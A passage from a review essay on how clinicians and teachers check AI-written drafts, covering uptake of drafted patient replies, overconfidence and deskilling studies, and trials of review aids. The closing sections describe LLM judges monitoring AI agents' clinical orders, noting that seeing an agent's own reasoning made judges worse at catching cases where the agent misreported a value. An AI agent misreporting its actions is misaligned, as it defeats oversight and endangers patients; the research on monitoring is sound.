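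### Drafted replies to patients

Clinicians seem much less willing to use AI drafts when they answer patients' messages. In *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) found seven studies of these drafts in live use, all using GPT-4 within Epic, a widely used medical records system. In the three studies that reported how often clinicians started from the AI's draft instead of a blank reply, the rates were 12%, 17.5% and 20%.

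In the pilot that began at 17.5%, the rate later rose to 35.8%. The clinicians may have come to like the drafts more, but nurses had also joined by then, and in another pilot nurses were more enthusiastic than doctors. Clinicians in the same pilot used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which covered research up to September 2025, also found that clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Newer models may write drafts that clinicians use more often.

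The low rates suggest that clinicians do not accept these drafts automatically. This is reassuring because about 7% of GPT-4's replies posed a risk of severe harm or death in a simulation with invented messages from cancer patients. But clinicians may also reject good drafts because a short reply is quick to write. A clinic note takes longer to write from scratch, which may be one reason why physicians at Davis kept most of the scribe's words.

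Two of the pilots measured how long clinicians took to reply, and neither found a significant change. In one, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading and sent longer replies. They often kept the draft's pleasantries but changed its substance. In the other, clinicians still reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. Usage rates leave out any time clinicians spend reading drafts that they then reject.

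Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a much larger analysis, of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers built a tool to compare AI replies with real ones. The AI replies were often too long, left out follow-up questions or included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested the drug might require a change in diet, but her physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

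The researchers warn that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than they would have spent writing the reply. They estimated the amount of editing from the differences between the AI's text and the physicians' replies, and left measuring actual editing time to a later study. These differences are an uncertain guide to time, because a physician might be happy to send a draft that she would have worded differently, or might spend several minutes looking up a dose and then change one number. The finding that editing falls by 26% when a model adapts to individual physicians therefore doesn't show that physicians would save 26% of their time.

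Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says physicians he works with report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. This figure is their impression, and the results of pilots that measured time are a reason for caution. Burdick also guesses that a draft saves physicians much effort only if they edit less than 30% of it.

### Use and checking in schools

In the Center for Democracy and Technology's survey, more than half of the special education teachers reported using AI for IEPs or accommodation plans, but the figure does not show how carefully they checked the results.

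The same uncertainty applies to the time savings that teachers in Mesquite report. If they spend 30 of the 45 minutes per IEP checking the draft, the saving comes mostly from faster writing. If they spend five minutes checking it, some of the saving may come from less careful review.

A district could learn more by keeping the AI's first drafts and comparing them with the signed plans, as the researchers at Irvine did with clinic notes. It would have to interpret the edits just as cautiously. A teacher might reword a sound goal to match a state standard, much as a doctor edits a note for billing, and leave Leo's false baseline unchanged because the goal reads well. The district would also need to check a sample of signed plans against pupils' files. Schools have an advantage here because a pupil's file remains available long after a clinic may have deleted its recordings.

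Harm would be harder to detect. If Leo missed his reading goal, nobody would record it as an AI error unless someone went back to his September scores.

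## How working with AI affects self-assessment and skill

Schools and clinics seldom find out which errors a reviewer missed, so reviewers usually have to judge for themselves whether they have checked a draft well enough. This takes metacognition, which means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. Reviewers monitor their thinking when they judge how well they understand something or how likely they are to be right, and they control it when they act on that judgment, for example by rereading a passage, looking something up or deciding to stop.

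Review can fail because a teacher misjudges what she knows, which is a failure of monitoring. If Nora's teacher overestimates her understanding of hearing tests, she may approve a wrong interpretation of one and spend her time on the reading goal, which she would have got right anyway. If Leo's teacher is sure she remembers his scores, she won't open his file. Review can also fail through poor control, which better self-knowledge would not fix. For example, a teacher may know that she is unsure about a figure and sign the plan anyway because the meeting starts in five minutes.

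Researchers often measure monitoring by calibration, the match between how confident a person is and how often that person is right. A well-calibrated doctor who is 70% sure of each of 100 diagnoses will be right about 70 times. To find errors, a reviewer also needs to feel less sure of the wrong sentences in a draft than of the right ones. If she felt 70% sure of every sentence and 70% were right, she would be perfectly calibrated but would not know which sentences to check.

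### Overestimation with and without ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the admission test for American law schools. They got 12.98 right on average but estimated 16.50. The comparison group, 3,543 people who had attempted the same problems without AI in an earlier study, averaged 9.45. The paper gives the improvement as three points and the overestimate as four, though both are about 3.5.

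ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, so the typical participant scored slightly lower than they would have by copying its answers. When asked how they had used it, 59% described relying on it heavily and 22% using it to check answers they had worked out themselves.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same participant, choosing the one with the higher rating would identify the right answer about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. For 36 of the 246 participants, the ratings were no better than guessing. A reviewer whose confidence differed so little between right and wrong answers could not rely on it to decide which sentences to recheck.

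People who rated their own technical understanding of AI highly tended to overestimate their scores more. The correlation was only 0.21, so these ratings account for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Because participants rated their own understanding, the correlation may partly reflect people who overrate themselves at everything. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. This would fit the finding that physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed wrong advice, although that trial did not measure self-assessment.

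A norm population is a weaker comparison than a randomized group. When researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, the groups differ at the start only by chance. The 3,543 people in the norm population took the test at another time, for other researchers, and may have differed from the ChatGPT users in ability or motivation. They also answered a slightly different question, because the ChatGPT users had to estimate how many problems they had solved "using the AI".

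Fernandes and colleagues made a better comparison in their second study, which included its own group without AI. They promised all participants a bonus for estimating their own scores accurately, in case people in the first study had not tried to. After exclusions, 452 people remained.

| | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
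| Without AI (207 people) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

ChatGPT users again scored more than three points higher, but people without AI overestimated themselves by just as much. The norm population had been a good guide to how people score without AI, but not to how they judge themselves. The second comparison also has faults. The researchers split the sample in two, but the paper does not report that they did so at random. They also excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only five from the other, nearly all for finishing too quickly. Still, the title of Aalto University's statement claims more than the two studies together show.

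The result is less reassuring when we count errors instead of right answers. ChatGPT users thought they had made about three errors but had made nearly seven, so their estimate was only 43% of the actual number. People without AI thought they had made about six and had made about ten, so their estimate was 62% of the actual number. A reviewer who expects fewer than half of the actual errors will probably stop looking too soon, like the worker in Lijo's model who believed the error rate was a tenth of its true value.

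### Who overestimates most

In many studies of self-assessment, weak performers overestimate themselves most, while strong performers are more accurate or underestimate themselves. Psychologists call this the Dunning–Kruger effect. One explanation is that doing good work and recognizing it take the same skill. Chance also contributes, since someone who scores badly through bad luck will look overconfident.

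Fernandes and colleagues used a statistical model to allow for chance, and in both studies they found the effect among people without AI but not among ChatGPT users. The raw scores look less clear-cut. Among ChatGPT users in the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated their scores by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. But the highest scorers had 16 out of 20, so they could not have overestimated by more than four points.

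Liao, Chuan and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Knowing*, studied 506 people who evaluated the accuracy of health information written by AI. They found the usual pattern of weak performers overestimating their ability and strong performers underestimating theirs. How far people misjudged themselves depended on how much they knew about cancer.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) offers a theory that might explain the difference. People can normally learn something about their ability from the quality of their work, but with AI, a novice can produce an essay that reads like an expert's. If people still judge themselves by what they produce, weak and strong performers will rate themselves more alike. This could have happened with the law school problems, where ChatGPT supplied much of the answer. In the study by Liao and colleagues, people had to judge the AI's text, so their scores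 presumably still depended on what they knew. Koch's review covers research up to March 2026 but does not discuss that study, so this explanation is an inference. Researchers could test it by giving the same people both tasks.

Reviewing a draft resembles both tasks. Nora's teacher gets a better-written profile than she might have produced herself, which could make her feel she understands Nora well. But to spot the wrong inference about attention, she has to know something about hearing loss. If teachers follow the pattern Liao and colleagues found, those who know least about hearing loss will overestimate how well they have checked that part of the profile.

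Koch also cites experiments on what causes misplaced confidence. In one, with 301 participants, longer explanations from an LLM made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another, people's confidence in their own judgments moved toward the confidence an AI system expressed, and stayed there after the system was removed.

Reviewers need enough confidence to overrule an AI draft, and a sound basis for that confidence. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers, those with more confidence in their own abilities reported putting more effort into evaluating AI output, while those with more trust in AI reported less. But in an experiment with 249 people, those who overestimated their competence tended to reject good AI advice. Koch argues that AI makes people's self-assessments less accurate, but the main evidence for this is the work of Fernandes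 and colleagues, whose second study does not support it.

### Students who did not become overconfident

A teacher who works with AI might also misjudge how well she could do without it. *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration* (Ballotti, 2026) tested this with students who had just watched a statistics lecture. Ballotti randomly assigned them to practice with constant, delayed or no access to AI. The students then predicted how they would do on a test without help before taking it.

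In Ballotti's dissertation, students with constant access to AI predicted significantly lower scores for themselves than students with no AI, while students with delayed access did not. Ballotti found no sign of the overconfidence reported in earlier research on other kinds of help. The dissertation concludes that practicing with AI harmed learning and that delaying access had no significant benefit. However, the abstract also mentions small positive effects on learning, which are hard to reconcile with that conclusion, so the result for predictions is clearer than the result for learning.

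These students predicted how they would do without AI, whereas Fernandes and colleagues mainly asked people how they had done with it. The researchers also asked the ChatGPT users in their first study how many problems they would have solved alone. The average answer was 11.61, about five fewer than with ChatGPT. People seem to realize that AI is doing part of the work. So a teacher may know that she couldn't have written Nora's profile so well herself and still overestimate how carefully she has checked it.

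### Losing a skill and never learning it

Using AI for a task can also change how well a person does it without AI. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing mental work, such as remembering or reasoning, to an outside tool. A therapist who has an AI scribe write the session notes offloads some of the work of recalling the session. Van Zyl worries that therapists who only edit such notes will remember their cases less well and reflect on them less.

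The evidence for this concern comes mostly from other groups. Van Zyl cites a study of 666 members of the public in which those who used AI more showed weaker critical thinking. AI may weaken critical thinking, or people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more. The commentary also cites an experiment in which people who used an LLM to write essays showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, and treats this as evidence of lasting change. Weaker connectivity during an easier task does not show that the change lasts, and other researchers have pointed out that the experiment was small.

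An experienced teacher who has written hundreds of reading goals might become less skilled at writing them after several years of editing AI drafts. A new teacher who has always used AI might never learn what a realistic baseline looks like, a problem van Zyl calls "inhibition to upskilling". The experienced teacher might recover her skill with practice, but the new teacher would have to learn it from the beginning.

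Researchers also need different evidence to detect a loss of skill and a failure to learn. For a loss, they can compare the same skilled people's unaided work before and after they use AI. For a failure to learn, they need similar learners who study without AI. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that records of AI use cannot be used to detect either, because they show what people produced with AI and not what they could do without it. An archive of signed IEPs has the same limitation.

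### Colonoscopy after doctors have used AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the best-known evidence that clinicians lose skill, a study in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four centers introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some dates but not others. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI. The 19 doctors, all highly experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centers introduced AI and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

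The doctors may have become less watchful because they were used to the AI's prompts. But the study was observational, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which makes the drop more surprising because men are more likely to have adenomas. Zhou also notes that it is unclear whether the later patients who had a colonoscopy without AI were selected purely at random, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find.

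The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* adds that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures with AI, which is also below the 28.4% from before AI arrived. Either the doctors' skills had declined by more than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. If differences between patients explain part of the drop, the loss of skill is smaller than six points.

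The doctors also did not clearly miss more of the most dangerous growths. They found advanced adenomas at almost the same rate before and after, and they found cancer in 0.8% of patients before and 1.2% after. Both are too rare for a firm comparison.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that the doctors may have redirected their skill instead of losing it. A doctor who can count on AI to mark growths may concentrate on exposing every part of the bowel. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a published reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as generating a hypothesis, not settling the matter.

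A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
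|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. The results for the less experienced doctors are uncertain, because three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The less experienced group had also gained more than a year of extra practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

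Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study, does not fit this explanation well. A hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline.

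Detection even improved among the doctors there who had been good at finding adenomas before AI was introduced. The study excluded procedures by novices, so it can't show whether beginners learn as well when they train with AI as without it.

Of the three studies, Sánchez's review includes only the Polish one, and Sánchez rates the evidence for loss of skill as a signal that needs confirming. The Norwegian and Japanese results are a further reason for caution. None of the studies involved teachers or therapists, and searching a video for growths is quite different from checking a profile against a file.

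### Learning with AI, then taking a test without it

Researchers have run more randomized experiments on learning, mostly with students and members of the public. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues recruited American adults to solve fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar and could ask it for the answers. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone.

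In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for those who had not. They also skipped more problems (20% against 11%). But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. A second experiment removed this flaw by testing everyone before AI was available, and the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%).

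People who said they mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain the gap, although the groups had done about equally well beforehand. Because the final problems came minutes later and pay did not depend on the answers, the experiments may show a brief loss of motivation more than a loss of skill.

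Fan summarizes experiments by several other groups, some with much longer delays.

| Participants | What they did with AI | Result on a later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| High school students (Bastani and colleagues) | Practiced math with an unrestricted GPT-4 tutor | 17% lower scores than students without AI |
| High school students (Bastani and colleagues) | Practiced math with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints | No detectable difference |
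| Software engineers (Shen and Tamkin) | Learned an unfamiliar programming library | 17% lower scores |
| Undergraduates (Barcaui) | Studied with an unrestricted chatbot | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| 211 adults and students (Contractor and Reyes) | Studied with an AI assistant | Higher by 0.27 standard deviations |

The software engineers show that professionals, like students, can fail to learn. A skilled professional becomes a learner again when the material is new, as a teacher does when she writes her first plan for a pupil with hearing loss.

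Good results during practice with AI can hide weaker learning. Bastani's students did 48% better on practice problems with the unrestricted tutor, then worse on the exam. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar gap with logic puzzles, which people solved better with AI than after it was taken away. Participants chose whether to use AI, so those who found the puzzles harder may have used it more. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) looked for the same effect in millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform. Fan reports that after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on math problems that AI could solve, and their results fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones.

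The most important skill for human review is finding errors in a draft. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that none of the experiments it reviews tested people's checking skill after a delay, and that the experiments do not establish a lasting loss of that skill. In one that followed people for four weeks, they were more accurate while AI helped them, but their accuracy before getting help in each session did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new items just after using AI declined over the weeks.

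### When AI use leads to learning or reflection

In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, people who had used an AI assistant did better than the comparison group on a test taken without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. An improvement of 0.27 standard deviations would move an average person ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their advantage when they could no longer use it. As in Liu's experiments, people chose how to use the AI, so this result may partly reflect existing differences between them.

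Learners can also do the task themselves and have AI comment on the result. In a trial with 968 people, also summarized by Fan, participants practiced empathic communication while an AI system evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations. A new teacher could similarly write Leo's goal herself and ask an LLM to criticize it, though she would still have to open his file to find the baseline.

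*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) tested feedback and reflection with students who practiced therapeutic skills on a simulator for five weeks. After each session, the software randomly chose whether to give AI feedback and whether the student would be asked to reflect on the whole session or on particular things they had said. Students wrote the most when they received feedback and reflected on particular remarks. They also rated those sessions 1.29 points higher for usefulness to their learning, on a seven-point scale, than sessions with no feedback and a general reflection. Adding feedback to a general reflection made almost no difference to the ratings.

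The students rated only 91 of their 171 practice sessions. The ratings show how much they felt they had learned, and people often misjudge how much they have learned. To find out whether the students had become better therapists, researchers would have to observe them with clients, or at least test them without the software.

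## Trials of ways to improve review

Reviewers can't reliably tell how well they have checked a draft, so researchers have tested ways to help them. Some methods warn the reviewer about doubtful advice or present the advice differently. Others use software to look for errors before the reviewer does. Most of the trials described here took place in medicine and measured the quality of a decision, not the number of errors left in a signed document.

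### Warning lights

A warning can save reviewers time if it shows them which drafts need the most care. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 randomized trial of this idea with 72 physicians, all trained to use LLMs. They worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the researchers had put a serious error into the recommendation.

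One group of physicians saw only the AI's recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the second group 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

In an earlier trial by the same researchers, flawed advice lowered trained physicians' scores by 14 points, so the cues may make up for about half of such a loss. The comparison is loose because the two trials used different ChatGPT models. The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so if the cues helped only in the three flawed cases, the gain there was about 15 points. The later trial tested the traffic light and the accuracy figure only together, so it can't show which helped more.

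In the registered plan for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average sets the color of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above this but below 100%, and green if it is 100%. For example, if the usual accuracy is 85%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% average 75%, so the light is red. Ratings of 95%, 95% and 70% average about 87%, so the light is orange, even though one model's rating is well below 85%.

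A red light beside a sound recommendation wastes the physician's time and may lead her to reject good advice. An orange or green light beside a wrong recommendation could be worse than no light, because it may falsely reassure her. In the eye-tracking study described earlier, radiologists looked less carefully at mammograms that AI had wrongly marked as free of cancer, and missed more cancers. The strict rule for green makes false reassurance less likely, but it may also leave many recommendations orange, both right and wrong.

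The light probably had an easier task in the trial than it would have in a clinic. The researchers planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it had not made. In a clinic it would rate its own diagnoses, and whatever led it to a wrong one might also make it confident in it. The other two models would correct the average only if they did not make the same mistake, and LLMs often make the same mistakes.

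Errors were also far more common in the trial than they should be in practice. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of sound ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights mark a wrong recommendation. That share falls to 30% if 5% of recommendations are wrong, and physicians may learn to ignore the red lights.

### One recommendation or several

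Designers can also have an AI system offer several options, or only list options to avoid, so that the physician has to make the final choice. This might discourage blind acceptance. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 228 critical care physicians in the United States. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI system, which was not an LLM, found similar past cases and compared death rates under each treatment.

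Each physician chose treatments for four to six difficult cases, one of them without AI advice. In the other cases, each physician saw one of three forms of advice. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment, and a choice counted as optimal if it had their highest rating.

| Form of advice | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
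| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No advice | 47.1% | – |

Physicians did significantly better when given a single recommendation than when told which options to avoid. One might expect the opposite if a direct recommendation encouraged blind acceptance. However, no form of advice was significantly better or worse than none, so the single recommendation's nine-point advantage over no advice could be due to chance.

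Some physicians did follow the recommendation uncritically. Physicians who saw it chose the recommended plan in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for those who had not seen it, and the increase was about the same for good and poor advice. But others improved on poor advice by choosing a plan one step away from it, for example with the same amount of fluid but one more drug. These plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a simple recommendation let physicians give more attention to the patient. One physician wrote that it felt as if someone else were watching and judging the decision.

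Some physicians were frustrated when a list included opposing treatment options. When the AI's list wrongly advised against good treatments, physicians chose those treatments in 4.1% of cases, compared with 15.5% without advice.

These results apply to hard cases, which the researchers selected because AI advice is most useful and least reliable there. Adjusting a poor treatment recommendation may also produce a good one, but adjusting a false number usually produces another false number. If Leo's teacher vaguely remembers a baseline of 35, sees 60 in the draft and settles on 48, his goal will still be wrong. Three alternative goals with the same invented baseline would not help her either.

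### Whether the physician or the AI goes first

A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare it with. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared answering before and after seeing the AI's analysis, with 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4 they had instructed to work as a partner. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group wrote their own answers first, then pasted them into the tool and could revise them. In both groups, the tool could also produce a table of agreements and disagreements, with a critique of each diagnosis.

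Physicians who saw the AI's output first averaged 85%, while those who gave their own answers first averaged 82%, up from 75% before they saw any AI output. The three-point difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from about 2 points in favor of the physician going first to 8 points in favor of the AI going first. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, which was statistically significant.

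Physicians also took longer when they decided first. Cases took an average of 631 seconds when the AI went first and 688 seconds when the physician did. The second average rose to 723 seconds after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. With 20 such cases a day, the extra 92 seconds per case would add about half an hour to a doctor's work.

This does not settle whether deciding first protects physicians from wrong advice. Among physicians who decided first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after they saw the AI's answer and fell in 12. The other group has no matching count because its physicians never recorded an independent answer. The researchers also did not plant errors in the advice.

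The second group may also have been at a disadvantage because the tool often repeated the physician's diagnoses when it received them with the case. Designers could avoid this by giving the AI only the case and showing its answer after the physician has committed to a diagnosis. Before reading a long draft, a reviewer might write down only the main facts. Leo's teacher could look up his baseline and note "35, stammers, needs a progress measure" in a minute or two, without writing the whole plan.

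### Step-by-step explanations

An explanation might help a reviewer spot faulty reasoning, but might also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from images and short descriptions.

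| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often radiologists gave the same answer as GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% for the first diagnosis | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

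(Where the last column gives a range, the rate depended on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.)

Radiologists gained most from step-by-step reasoning, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. The last column gives little support for this conclusion, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. Much of their advantage may come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step, which could account for up to five points of the 7.2-point difference between the two groups.

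To allow for this, the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, and step-by-step reasoning still did best. When they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared, with 94.0% accuracy compared with 95.8% for the list of five. But this restriction may also have removed the cases where an explanation could make the most difference.

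The list of five did badly even though it contained the right diagnosis in 80% of cases. When the first item was wrong, most radiologists still gave it as their answer. Like the sepsis results, this suggests that listing alternatives does not by itself make reviewers consider them.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations often contained errors. It also points out that a model can reach an answer for one reason and give another. A teacher who reads a sensible explanation of Nora's supposed attention difficulty still has to check it against her hearing test.

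### Flags for missing content

Explanations can't help reviewers find information that an AI system has left out. Bedi and colleagues developed CARE, software that flags source sentences that seem both important and missing from the AI's summary. An LLM scores each source sentence for importance and for whether the summary covers it. The researchers set the cutoffs for these scores using documents with known omissions, aiming to leave no more than 15% of omissions unflagged on average.

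Three clinicians used these flags in 37 of their 75 reviews.

| Share of omissions | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Flagged by the software | – | 56.7% |
| Highlighted, flagged or both | 50.4% | 79.0% |

The paper's main result is the rise from 50.4% to 79.0%, but the 79.0% includes omissions that the software flagged and the clinician did not highlight. Clinicians' own highlights rose by about ten points, which could be due to chance. Reviews took no longer with flags (an average of 11.3 minutes, against 11.4 without).

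The flags don't seem to have made clinicians careless about the rest of the source. The software missed 43.3% of the omissions, and the clinicians found about half of these, much the same share as without flags.

The study doesn't show that the flags improved the finished summaries. Using software to check the summaries, the researchers found that editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without flags. Clinicians also edited false sentences about as often whether or not CARE had flagged them. With only three clinicians, the study could have missed a real benefit.

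Flags are also less practical for long documents. To meet its target, CARE flagged 15 of the 52 sentences in a typical doctor–patient conversation, but 71 of the 115 (62%) in a hospital record. A clinician who has to look at that much of a record saves little time compared with reading all of it. A pupil's file with years of assessments might cause the same problem.

### Why LLM judges overlook omissions

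A hospital could have an LLM judge check every draft before a clinician sees it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested this approach on 500 pairs of clinical notes. Each pair contained a sound note and a copy with one error (an omission, addition or alteration). The researchers, from the evaluation company Composo, gave the judges the transcript and measured how often the judges scored the faulty copy lower, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

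Eight judge designs were tested on pairs of notes, one sound and one faulty. They scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it had an omission. When the judges saw one note at a time, as they would in a clinic, none reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than sound ones.

The researchers think this is because a judge can check a false statement against the transcript, whereas an omission leaves no text to check. They tried rewording the instructions, taking a vote among several judgments and using software to improve the prompt. These changes mostly made judges stricter or more lenient, without making them usefully better at telling faulty notes from sound ones.

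Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. For Nora's profile, this would mean asking questions such as "Does the profile mention that she wears a hearing aid?" instead of "Is anything important missing?" About a third of the improvement came from the list alone, and the rest came from checking each fact with a separate yes-or-no question.

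The researchers tested two versions. A series of separate steps detected 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of sound notes. A single prompt containing the whole procedure detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost per note. The optimizing software had produced this prompt on its own.

Suppose 300 of a clinic's 1,000 notes have an omission of this kind. The separate steps would find 74 of these notes, miss 226 and raise 19 false alarms. The single prompt would find 111, miss 189 and raise 43 false alarms. The separate steps have the advantage that each flag includes the missing fact and how serious it is, so a doctor can check it quickly.

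Neither version could handle facts that appeared elsewhere in the note. If Nora's profile did not state her hearing loss but ended with "keep spare hearing aid batteries in class", a judge might count the hearing loss as covered, but a teacher planning where Nora should sit could easily miss it. This problem is common because about a third of the facts in the sound notes appeared more than once.

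Physicians in the planted-error study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as other errors, so they did not have the same weakness. A clinic could therefore have a judge check the statements in a draft while its doctors concentrate on what is missing, but it would need to test whether the doctors then stop noticing false statements that the judge has passed.

### What a judge needs to see

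Some AI systems now place orders in patients' records as well as writing notes. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested whether judges can find errors in such orders. Ghafouri took correct runs of AI agents in a simulated record system, plus some scripted runs, and made 416 copies, each with one error, such as the wrong patient, ten times the right dose or a skipped blood test. Six LLM judges then assessed the correct and faulty runs separately.

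The table shows how much more often the judges flagged faulty runs than the correct runs they came from.

| What the judges saw | Errors that left the final answer unchanged | Errors that changed the final answer | False alarms on correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | −1 point | 0 points | 54% |
| Also the AI's actions | 46 points | 16 points | 39% |
| Also the data that the record system returned | 81 points | 68 points | 7% |
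| Also the AI's own reasoning | 81 points | 59 points | 6% |
| All of this, with a safety checklist as instructions | 83 points | 65 points | 6% |

Judges who saw only the final answer flagged more than half of the correct runs and couldn't tell them from the faulty ones. Adding data from the patient's record reduced false alarms the most. Showing judges the AI's reasoning didn't improve their judgments overall, and it made them worse at noticing when the AI had misreported a value. A hospital that wants its judges to catch such errors should therefore give them the patient's record before the AI's account of what it did.

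A medical version of one model also did worse than the general version and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. A hospital therefore can't assume that medical training makes a model a better checker.

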